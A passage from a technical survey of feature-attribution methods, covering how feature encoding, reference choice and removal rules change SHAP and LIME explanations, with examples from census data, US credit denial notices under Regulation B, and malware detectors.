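If the lender had instead trained the model on brackets, the model could not distinguish a 30-year-old from a 49-year-old, and the bracket would be the right unit for the explanation. So the safest coding is the one the model receives. An analyst can still use a coarser coding for readability, but should report what it leaves out, here the −0.067 for being 30 rather than merely under 50.

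Another problem with the reply is that it would justify unhelpful attributions. If the analyst put all ages in a single bracket, age would get an attribution of zero for every applicant, even though the score depends only on age. Zero correctly measures how much it matters that an applicant has an age at all, but no applicant would ask about that.

### One category in several columns

Many models accept only numbers, so engineers often use one-hot encoding for categories. Each category gets its own column, which contains 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. Hwang and colleagues point out that this can make explanations redundant or confusing, as when a smoking feature is split into "smoker" and "non-smoker".

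Suppose smoking adds 0.2 to a patient's risk score, half the background patients smoke, and the patient in question does not. At least three formulas describe this model, and each real patient gets the same score from all of them.

| Formula | Attribution of "smoker" | Attribution of "non-smoker" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × smoker | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 − 0.2 × non-smoker | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
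| 0.1 + 0.1 × smoker − 0.1 × non-smoker | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

If exercise contributed −0.07, it would rank below smoking under the first two formulas and above both smoking columns under the third. The ranking would then depend on how training divided the weight between two columns that carry the same information. Adding up a category's columns before ranking solves the problem in this example, and Hwang and colleagues do this when they measure the total effect of race.

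### Experiments on census data

Hwang and colleagues tested how much the encoding of features affects explanations, using two data sets from the American Community Survey for Virginia in 2018. In the first, with 46,144 people and 8 features, they predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the second, with 25,524 people and 16 features, they predicted whether a person has public health insurance. They used XGBoost classifiers, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and explained the predictions with SHAP.

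In one set of experiments, researchers recoded the data and trained a new model each time. They divided age into brackets either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. On the income data, age received larger attributions and a higher average rank as the number of brackets grew. For some people its rank changed by as many as 20 places, and where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The data has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists one-hot columns separately. The size of the shift therefore partly reflects how the other features are coded.

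For race, they started from four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) and compared each with everyone else combined. The average attribution of race fell in every case. With White against the rest, it fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. With Asian against the rest, both figures fell sharply, yet the average attribution was higher than before among the few people for whom race still ranked first, so an average can hide a large effect on a small group.

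These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem because the retrained models, like the privately trained X-ray networks, may actually work differently. Models trained on coarse age brackets may rely less on age.

The other experiments avoid this problem because the model stays fixed and only the explainer's inputs change. For one person in the income data, dividing age into 12 brackets moved it from first to fifth place and reduced its weight to 0.37. (The paper gives the original weight as 0.99 in one place and −0.59 in another.) On the insurance data, merging White and Black into one category reduced the importance of race to almost zero. A provider could exploit this sensitivity to make a model's reliance on a protected characteristic look smaller than it is.

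Hwang and colleagues also measured fidelity, which they define as the percentage of recoded explanations that still add up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction.

| Coding | Income data | Insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| Age in two brackets | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Age in seven brackets | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| White + Black, Asian + Other | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| White, Black, Asian + Other | 99.7% | 99.7% |

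The percentages for race are high, but they are weak evidence that the attribution of race is right. If race rarely changes a decision from no to yes, an explanation that ignores race will match nearly every decision. The linear surrogate of the three-feature model also matched every yes or no despite large errors, and with a cutoff of 0.5 the recoded explanation in the age example would do the same.

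A stricter test would change the feature in the coding the model uses. Replacing the applicant's age of 30 with each background age raises the score by 0.10 on average, so the attribution of −0.025 is off by 0.075. An auditor who receives only the recoded data can't run this test, which supports Hwang and colleagues' recommendation that audits also cover data engineering decisions.

### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

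In US consumer lending, choices like these have legal consequences. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on lending discrimination, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them that they have a right to those reasons. The statement must indicate the principal reasons, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by BankersOnline. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants that their score was too low.

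The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, addresses both fidelity and comprehensibility in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but is stricter about fidelity. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. On comprehensibility, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

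Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. They can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. In the terms Zytek and colleagues use, the reasons must be readable but need not be meaningful.

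These requirements remain in force, although the guidance and rules around them have changed. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and a later one on the proper use of sample forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). According to Shanklin and colleagues, the 2022 circular had confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. Withdrawing the circulars did not change the regulation itself. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the agency said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

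A final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test", which had allowed claims over practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The National Consumer Law Center opposes the rule, but its legal guide, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, lists denial notices among the parts that the rule left unchanged. The guide gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date and describes a lawsuit in Washington, DC to overturn the rule. Two other organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

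In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions about them.

### From features to reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one for complex models. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure with four steps:

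1. Group closely related features into reasons that an applicant can understand, such as "late payments".
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Compute the baseline Shapley value of each group, switching whole groups from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's.
4. Name the groups with the largest contributions.

They measure the changes in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default. Higher values mean more risk.

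Their example is a neural network with ten features, trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. They constrained it so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk, because lenders could not defend the reasons given by a model that broke this rule. On test data, the constrained network ranked customers by risk slightly better than an unconstrained one.

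The lender in the example refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The reference applicant's probability is 1.6%, and one refused applicant's is 85.8%. The table divides the difference between these two probabilities among groups of features, first by adding up the attributions of the separate features in each group and then by treating each group as one unit.

| Reason | Features | Separate attributions, added up | Attribution of the group |
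|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Credit age | 1 | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balance | 2 | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | 2 | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Inquiries | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping makes the notice more useful. Without it, the four largest attributions were late accounts in the past 12 months (1.850), the amount past due (1.712), credit age (1.565) and late accounts in the past six months (0.984). Three of these reasons are about late payments and largely overlap, and a notice with only two reasons would have omitted credit age. With grouping, two reasons cover both late payments and credit age.

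Grouping some features can also change the attributions of features left ungrouped. Credit age was left ungrouped, but its attribution rose by 14% because other features were grouped. To see how, suppose a model adds a 60-point penalty only when an applicant has late accounts, money past due and a short credit history. Shapley values divide this penalty equally among the three features, so each gets 20 points and the two late-payment features get 40 together. If the lender groups those two first, the penalty is divided equally between late payments and credit history, which get 30 points each.

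A lender can't get a group's value by computing attributions for separate features with standard software and adding them up. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) make the same point in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, and add that a group's value doesn't show which of its features the lender should name. If "revolving credit" is the leading reason, the cause could be a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, and an applicant would respond differently to each.

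The regulation also restricts grouping. Appendix C, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, says that a lender that considers bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately. A lender whose scorecard has one line for each kind of reference clearly considers them distinct. It is less clear whether a lender considers three kinds of late payment distinct merely because its neural network has an input column for each. If it does, "late payments" may be too broad a reason, even though it is easier to read.

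### Which choices the setting justifies

Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this procedure can be justified by the purpose of a denial notice. They examine the choice of reference applicant and the treatment of interacting features, but take the grouping as given.

They conclude that the reference should be an approved applicant close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. One method the official commentary accepts compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with an outstanding applicant does that less well.

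Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their example uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which is far from the cutoff. The effect is clearest for a second refused applicant, whose predicted probability of default is 29.4%. In log-odds, this applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cutoff. About 93% of the difference that the attributions explain is therefore irrelevant to whether the lender approves the loan.

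Choosing a reference close to the cutoff still doesn't determine which reason comes first. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 approved applicants just on the other side of the cutoff. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency was the leading reason when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of these approved applicants. With the same model, revolving credit use came first when the comparison was with approved applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average. The commentary also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, so lenders have considerable freedom in choosing the reference.

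Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
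| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either omitted factor would help the applicant more. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. However, dividing the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, and it makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the regulation that settles whether the phrase has that meaning.

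The grouping of features, which they don't examine, can determine which reason comes first. If the lender treated credit history and utilisation as one reason, that reason would get the full 4 points and come first.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. Suppose either a short credit history or high utilisation is enough to trigger the 4 points, and this applicant has both. The two factors are then substitutes, like $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the three-feature model, so this method gives both zero, while their Shapley values are still 2 each. The same Shapley values therefore describe an applicant who needs to fix only one of two problems and an applicant who has to fix both. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted, so lenders need not say in the notice which case applies.

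## What happens when dependent features are removed one at a time

Shapley values, LIME, infidelity, comprehensiveness and deletion curves all need a rule for replacing the values of removed features, because a model trained on ten inputs cannot run on nine. Using a reference applicant's values or zeros worked well enough in the small examples, where any combination of values made sense. In real data, features usually depend on each other, so changing one alone can produce a person or a file that could not exist.

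### Two removal rules

Suppose we keep the features in a set $S$ at the values $x_S$ of the input we want to explain, and remove the rest, $\bar S$. Both of the main rules fill the gaps with values from the data and average the model's outputs:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Interventional removal draws the missing values from the whole data set, regardless of the kept values. Conditional removal draws them only from cases that share the kept values. Some papers call the first rule "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the second "observational" or "on-manifold". The $v$ from either rule can go into the Shapley formula, and both give the same attributions if the features are independent.

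Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses age and having a driving licence as an example of dependent features, since nobody under 16 can have a licence. Suppose an insurer's data cover two 14-year-olds without licences and eight adults with them, and we want to explain the model's output for one of the teenagers. If we remove the licence feature interventionally, we keep the age at 14 and draw the licence value from all ten people. Eight times out of ten, the model scores a 14-year-old with a driving licence. Its training data included no such person, so its output could be almost anything. Conditional removal draws only from the two 14-year-olds, so the licence value stays "no licence".

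A stricter version of interventional removal draws every missing feature separately, which also breaks the links among the removed features. This creates even more impossible inputs, but analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated it the clearest of several kinds of Shapley explanation. Clarity ratings can therefore favour a rule that tests the model on less realistic inputs.

### How impossible inputs distort an explanation

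In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested the interventional rule on a problem where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. The researchers trained a detector that found every outlier, and counted an explanation of an outlier as correct only if those five features received the five largest Shapley values.

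With interventional removal, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate. Interventional removal causes errors because filling the gaps in a point near 0 with readings from a point near 1 creates a new outlier, which is what the detector is designed to detect.

### Four copies of one signal

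Conditional removal avoids these inputs but has a different problem, which Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, describe with a short proof. Suppose $m$ features $R_1, \dots, R_m$ all encode the same hidden fact, so that anyone who knows one of them can work out the others. An example is one measurement recorded in several units. The model uses only the first, $f = g(R_1)$. Under conditional removal,

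$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}[g(R_1)] & \text{if } S \text{ is empty} \\ g(r_1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

because any single copy reveals the value of $R_1$. Adding a feature to $S$ therefore changes $v$ only when $S$ was empty. In the Shapley formula, the empty set has a weight of $0!\,(m-1)!/m! = 1/m$, so every copy gets

$$\phi_j = \frac{g(r_1) - \mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]}{m}$$

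In other words, whichever copy arrives first takes all the credit, and each copy arrives first in $1/m$ of the orders.

Suppose a malware detector scores files from 0 to 1 using only byte entropy, a measure of how random a file's bytes look. It gives one file 0.90, and the average score is 0.50. The data also contain three other features that encode the same information, so $m = 4$.

| Feature | Used by the detector | Interventional | Conditional |
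|---|---|---|---|
| Byte entropy | Yes | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Copy 1 | No | 0 | 0.10 |
| Copy 2 | No | 0 | 0.10 |
| Copy 3 | No | 0 | 0.10 |

If the detector also used an unrelated feature that added 0.15 to the score, that feature would now rank above entropy, although entropy has nearly three times the effect. Adding up the values for the four copies restores the full 0.40, just as adding up the one-hot columns did for smoking. But the analyst has to know which features are copies, and copies in real data are rarely exact.

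### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Features don't have to be copies for this to happen. Mohseni and colleagues also consider a model that uses only $B$, so $f = g(B)$, in data that include another feature, $R$. They prove that the conditional Shapley value of $R$ is

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

This is nonzero whenever knowing $R$ changes the score one would expect.

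The lender's model $f = 2x_1$ from the discussion of principal components is of this kind. It uses income and ignores debt. The applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of −1, in standard deviations from the mean, and scores 2. Suppose income and debt are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.5. People with a debt of −1 then have an average income of −0.5 and an average score of −1, compared with an average score of 0 for everybody. Debt therefore gets ½ × (−1), or −0.5.

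| Removal rule | Correlation of income and debt | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Any | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows illustrate a third result in the paper, that the attribution of an unused feature can change sign when the data change. The same applicant, scored by the same model, would be told in one country that low debt counted against the application and in another that it counted in favour. Both attributions correctly describe what debt indicates about income. Where debt and income rise together, for example, low debt is a sign of low income. But borrowing more would not raise the applicant's score in either country, because the model does not use debt.

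### Why packing a program changes many features at once

Malware detection is a hard case for both rules because of packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. The program behaves as before, but the file looks very different. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, note that packers often alter a file's sections, the entropy of those sections and the table of imported functions, and may rewrite or remove the Rich Header, a record of the tools used to build the program. The changes vary by packer. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes that many packers lower entropy, contrary to the common belief that packing always raises it.

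Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, trained a classifier to recognise which packer had produced a file, and its precision and recall exceeded 99.99% for every packer. They also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program, so that only the features computed from the encrypted part differed between files. A classifier trained on these files could not tell harmless programs from malicious ones.

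Packing changes several features together, in recognisable combinations. Interventional removal of a single feature breaks up such a combination, so the detector may have to score, for example, a file with a packer's import table and section layout but the entropy of an ordinary program.

Conditional removal preserves the dependence between features but divides importance among them, so each sign of packing may look unimportant even when the detector relies heavily on packing. This would hide a serious fault, because harmless programs are often packed too. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, it flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs as malware. Mohammed and Zhang found that 85–90% of the features their explanation tool ranked as important reflected packing, file metadata or fragments of text rather than malicious behaviour.

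The sign of a feature's credit can also change from one collection to another, even when the detector ignores the feature. If a detector treats high entropy as suspicious and ignores section names, a name left behind by packers would get positive credit in a collection where most packers raise entropy and negative credit in one where most lower it.

### The experiments on malware detectors

Mohseni and colleagues looked for these effects in three collections of Windows programs: EMBER-2018, its successor EMBER-2024, and BODMAS. They trained detectors with XGBoost and LightGBM, which both combine many decision trees.

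They first measured how strongly the feature groups depend on each other by computing the average absolute correlation between the features of each pair of groups in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. Byte histograms, text strings and byte entropy formed a cluster, which was clearer in BODMAS. This supports the claim that the features are not independent.

The evidence from EMBER-2024 is weaker because it rests on interaction information, and features can interact in this sense while being independent. Interaction information is how much information two feature groups together give about the prediction, beyond what each gives alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the header, imports, digital signature and data directories (a table of where things are in the file). From this they conclude that interventional removal would create files unlike any real one. But suppose a model outputs 1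 when two coins land on different sides. Neither coin alone predicts the output and both together determine it, even though every combination of coins is possible.

Similarly, their proof about interventional removal establishes only that the mixed files follow a different distribution from real ones if groups of features are dependent at all. It doesn't show how many mixed files are impossible or how much they change the attributions.

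The second experiment, on EMBER-2018, tested the $1/m$ result. Mohseni and colleagues paired 20 features with exact copies. The originals' total attribution fell by 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.061, close to the 50% that the formula predicts for $m = 2$. The copies received 2.262. The researchers then increased the number of added copies per group of features from 0 to 100.

| Loss of credit for the original features, 0 to 100 copies | LightGBM | XGBoost |
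|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Median | 44.3% | 28.9% |
| Pattern | Settles between 40% and 50% | Erratic: some groups lose 80–90%, others briefly gain |

The formula predicts a loss of 99% for a feature with 100 copies. Mohseni and colleagues say the loss is much smaller because additional copies "enter few or no splits" in LightGBM's trees, so the detector behaves as if $m$ were about 2. They attribute XGBoost's erratic results to how it chooses splits and breaks ties between identical features.

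These explanations conflict with the paper's description of the detectors as fixed. A tree learner chooses splits and breaks ties only during training, so Mohseni and colleagues almost certainly retrained the detectors after adding the copies. The formula gives each copy the same credit as its original, but the copies received about 10% more in total. Errors in estimating the values could explain that gap.

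Retraining changes what the experiment shows, because the $1/m$ result is about a model that ignores the copies and a retrained detector may use them. If half of its relevant splits use the original feature and half use the copy, it is correct to divide the credit equally, and interventional SHAP would give much the same answer. The loss of 0.495 may therefore reflect how LightGBM built its trees. Detection performance stayed the same, but as the privately trained X-ray networks showed, this doesn't prove that the detectors worked the same way.

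The $1/m$ result follows from the definitions, so it doesn't need experimental support. How much credit conditional SHAP moves in a real detector, where the copies are inexact, remains untested. Researchers could measure this by leaving the detector unchanged and adding the copies only to the features given to a conditional explainer. The practical warning still holds, since a feature's apparent importance can depend on how many other columns carry the same signal, whether credit is divided in training or in the explanation.

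With tree models, analysts also need to know which removal rule their software applies. TreeSHAP, the usual program, has an interventional option, now the default, and a "path-dependent" one (Gnasso, 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*). When a tree splits on a removed feature, the path-dependent option follows both branches and weights them by their share of the training data. According to *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022), this implicitly assumes that the features used for splitting are independent of the others. Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent results roughly followed the interventional ones, so the path-dependent option is no substitute for conditional removal. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that this option can also give different explanations for two trees that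 compute the same function. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's attribution is positive in one such tree and negative in the other.

### Three repairs to fidelity scores

Off-distribution inputs also affect fidelity scores, because removing features may lower a score just by making the input unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, a network's classification accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still held enough information to classify most of them, and most of the original fall came from the inputs being unfamiliar.

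Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method under evaluation, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. A better explanation should make accuracy fall faster. By this measure, the three basic attribution methods they tried were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

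ROAR requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and trained five networks for each method at each level of removal, or 450 per image collection. ROAR also evaluates these new networks rather than the one being explained. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and the model uses only $x_1$. A new model trained without $x_1$ would use $x_2$ and be just as accurate, so ROAR would rate $x_1$ as unimportant, although the original model depends on it completely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, so they recommend testing several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the data set.

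The retrained networks can also learn from the pattern of removals. If an explanation outlines a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise, which would make a good explanation look bad. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR scores often improved when they altered attribution maps in ways that could not add any information about the model. They traced this to a bias towards blurry maps and found the same bias in a variant called ROAD.

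Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid retraining a network for every explanation method. They fine-tune the original model once on inputs with randomly chosen gaps, so that it gets used to missing features and the gaps reveal nothing about any explanation. They then remove a random part of the explanation and measure the loss of accuracy. If the input has $d$ features and the explanation names $s$ of them, the number removed is

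$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the explanation to remove and $\beta$ is the largest share of the input that was missing during fine-tuning. For example, take an image of 10,000 pixels and an explanation that covers 4,000 of them, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Half the explanation would be 2,000 pixels, but the limit is 1,000. A second score removes features from outside the explanation, where a small loss is better.

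To test this, Zheng and colleagues degraded an explanation method by increasing amounts, so they knew how the versions should rank. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. But its score describes the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different features from the original. The limit on removals can also hide the importance of features that substitute for each other. In the three-feature model, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ can replace each other, suppose only one feature may be removed. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ then causes no drop, while removing $x_3$ causes a drop of 0.2. Removing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would cause a drop of 0.8.

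The third approach keeps the model unchanged and makes the replacements realistic. Frye and colleagues train a generative model to fill in the missing features from the remaining ones, which approximates conditional removal. They also offer a more stable but less flexible alternative that learns $v_{\text{cond}}$ directly. In both cases, the second model's errors become errors in the explanation. Realistic replacements can also make removal uninformative. If we remove the 14-year-old's licence status, a good generator will always fill in "no licence" again, so the output won't change even if the insurer's model relies heavily on that feature.

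| Repair | Model tested | What it means if removing features has a large effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New networks | The labels are hard to learn without these features | Hundreds of training runs |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | A model used to gaps still needs these features | Fine-tuning, and limited removals |
| Generative replacement | The original | The remaining features can't supply the same information | Training a generator and checking its errors |

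### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about the two rules since at least 2019, when Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended interventional removal on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a real-world feature from the number entered into the model. A person's age affects whether they have a licence, but changing the age entered into the model doesn't change the licence entry. They argue that because the inputs cause the output, an explanation should show what happens when we set some inputs and leave the others alone, which is what $v_{\text{int}}$ computes. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to present conditional removal as the goal and interventional removal as an approximation to it.

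Rozenfeld agrees, argues that conditional removal treats correlation as causation, and regards impossible inputs as a practical problem caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation. The problem can still be large, as the outlier detector showed. Sarpong and Commey describe the opposite position, which Aas, Jullum and Løland took for risk management. On this view, testing a model on inputs that never occur can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

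Frye and colleagues make a stronger case for conditional removal. They trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional attribution of sex was zero for the second network, while conditional attributions were similar for both networks. A company could therefore hide discrimination from an interventional audit by training its model to infer sex from other features.

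However, a conditional attribution cannot show that a model infers sex. It would also credit sex in a model that used only income, if men and women had different incomes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over this "indirect influence". Some researchers want explanations to include it, while others think it paradoxical to credit an input that cannot affect the output. The paper finds serious problems with both approaches.

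Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. Their first example is a linear model of loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the most important, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average. The ranking helps real applicants only as far as they can change one feature without affecting the others.

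In their second example, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to recover those genes from a trained model. Conditional attributions found more of the genes than interventional ones because the model was a Lasso, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional removal shared the credit with the rest of the group. Chen and colleagues add that an Elastic Net spreads its weight across correlated genes by itself, so researchers can solve this problem by changing the model and keeping the interventional rule.

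Other methods are meant to separate the two kinds of information. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits attributions into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. In the loan example with a correlation of 0.5, income's 2.5 would consist of 2 from the model and 0.5 from dependence, and debt's −0.5 would come entirely from dependence. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features cause which, so that changing a person's age could change the licence but not the reverse. It requires causal knowledge that people often lack.

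Conditional removal is also harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this as its disadvantage, because it requires estimating how the missing features behave given the known ones. With 20 features, there are about a million sets of known features to consider. Gnasso has developed confidence intervals for a global version of these Shapley values. In 100 simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature, but the simulated features were independent, which makes the problem easier.

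Gnasso considers the choice unsettled and thinks the two rules measure different quantities. For many uses, though, the purpose determines which rule to use. US lenders can't cite debt as a reason for denying credit if their model ignores it, and a conditional explanation could lead them to cite it anyway. Someone who wants to know which genes to study next has little reason to care which of two correlated genes a particular model used. An auditor looking for discrimination could use both rules and investigate when a feature has a large conditional value but an interventional value of zero.

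A malware analyst may be able to avoid the choice by changing the program instead of its features. Aghakhani and colleagues ran about 50,000 programs through nine existing packers and their own, and 94.56% of the resulting files behaved as before. An analyst could pack a harmless program in the same way and run the detector on it before and after. The difference between the two scores would show the effect of packing as a whole, and both files would be real. It would not separate the effect of entropy from that of imports, but packers rarely change one without the other.

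## Why local explanations weaken as the number of features grows

A local explanation must cover a region small enough for a simple description to fit, yet large enough to include other cases that matter to the reader. In the loan example, which has two features, a region can meet both conditions. With a thousand features there may be no such region, partly because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and partly because a complex model can behave very differently at nearby inputs.

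### Distances lose their contrast

Suppose we draw two points at random from a standard Gaussian distribution with $d$ independent features. The squared difference averages 2 per feature, so the points are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. The standard deviation of the distance stays close to 1 however many features there are, so the relative spread of distances is

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

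With 1,000 features, two random points are about 45 apart, give or take 1 (2.2%), so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest. Methods that turn distances into weights therefore distinguish less between near and far points. *PACE* (2026) describes this problem in research on how cells develop.

LIME is one of these methods. Its default version for tables divides each feature into four brackets with equal numbers of training records, and gives each altered copy a random bracket for every feature. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out, a copy whose bracket differs from the input's on $k$ features gets the weight

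$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the width of the neighbourhood. LIME's source file, *lime tabular*, sets the default width to $0.75\sqrt{d}$, so the neighbourhood widens with the number of features.

| Features | Relative spread of Gaussian distances | Relative spread of LIME's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 12% |
| 100 | 7% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 1.2% |

LIME makes 5,000 perturbed copies of the input by default. With 1,000 features, even the closest copy differs from the input on about 700 features, and it gets only about 9% more weight than the farthest copy.

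Garreau and von Luxburg also work out what LIME computes when all the weights are equal. Their formula for the coefficient of feature $j$ simplifies to

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{same bracket for } j] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{different bracket for } j]$$

Both averages run over all values of the other features, so the applicant's own values for those features no longer matter. Adding columns that the loan model ignores is enough to cause this. Suppose the lender's file gains 998 such columns. Two applicants both earn 30 thousand euros, which puts them in the lowest income bracket, but only one has missed payments. The 60-point deduction for low income together with missed payments applies only to that applicant. If half of LIME's copies have missed payments, equal weights would make the deduction contribute −30 to the income coefficient of both applicants.

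Equal weights are harmless if the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients are then proportional to the model's coefficients at any width, and that features the model does not use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Equal weights do harm when the effect of one feature depends on the values of others.

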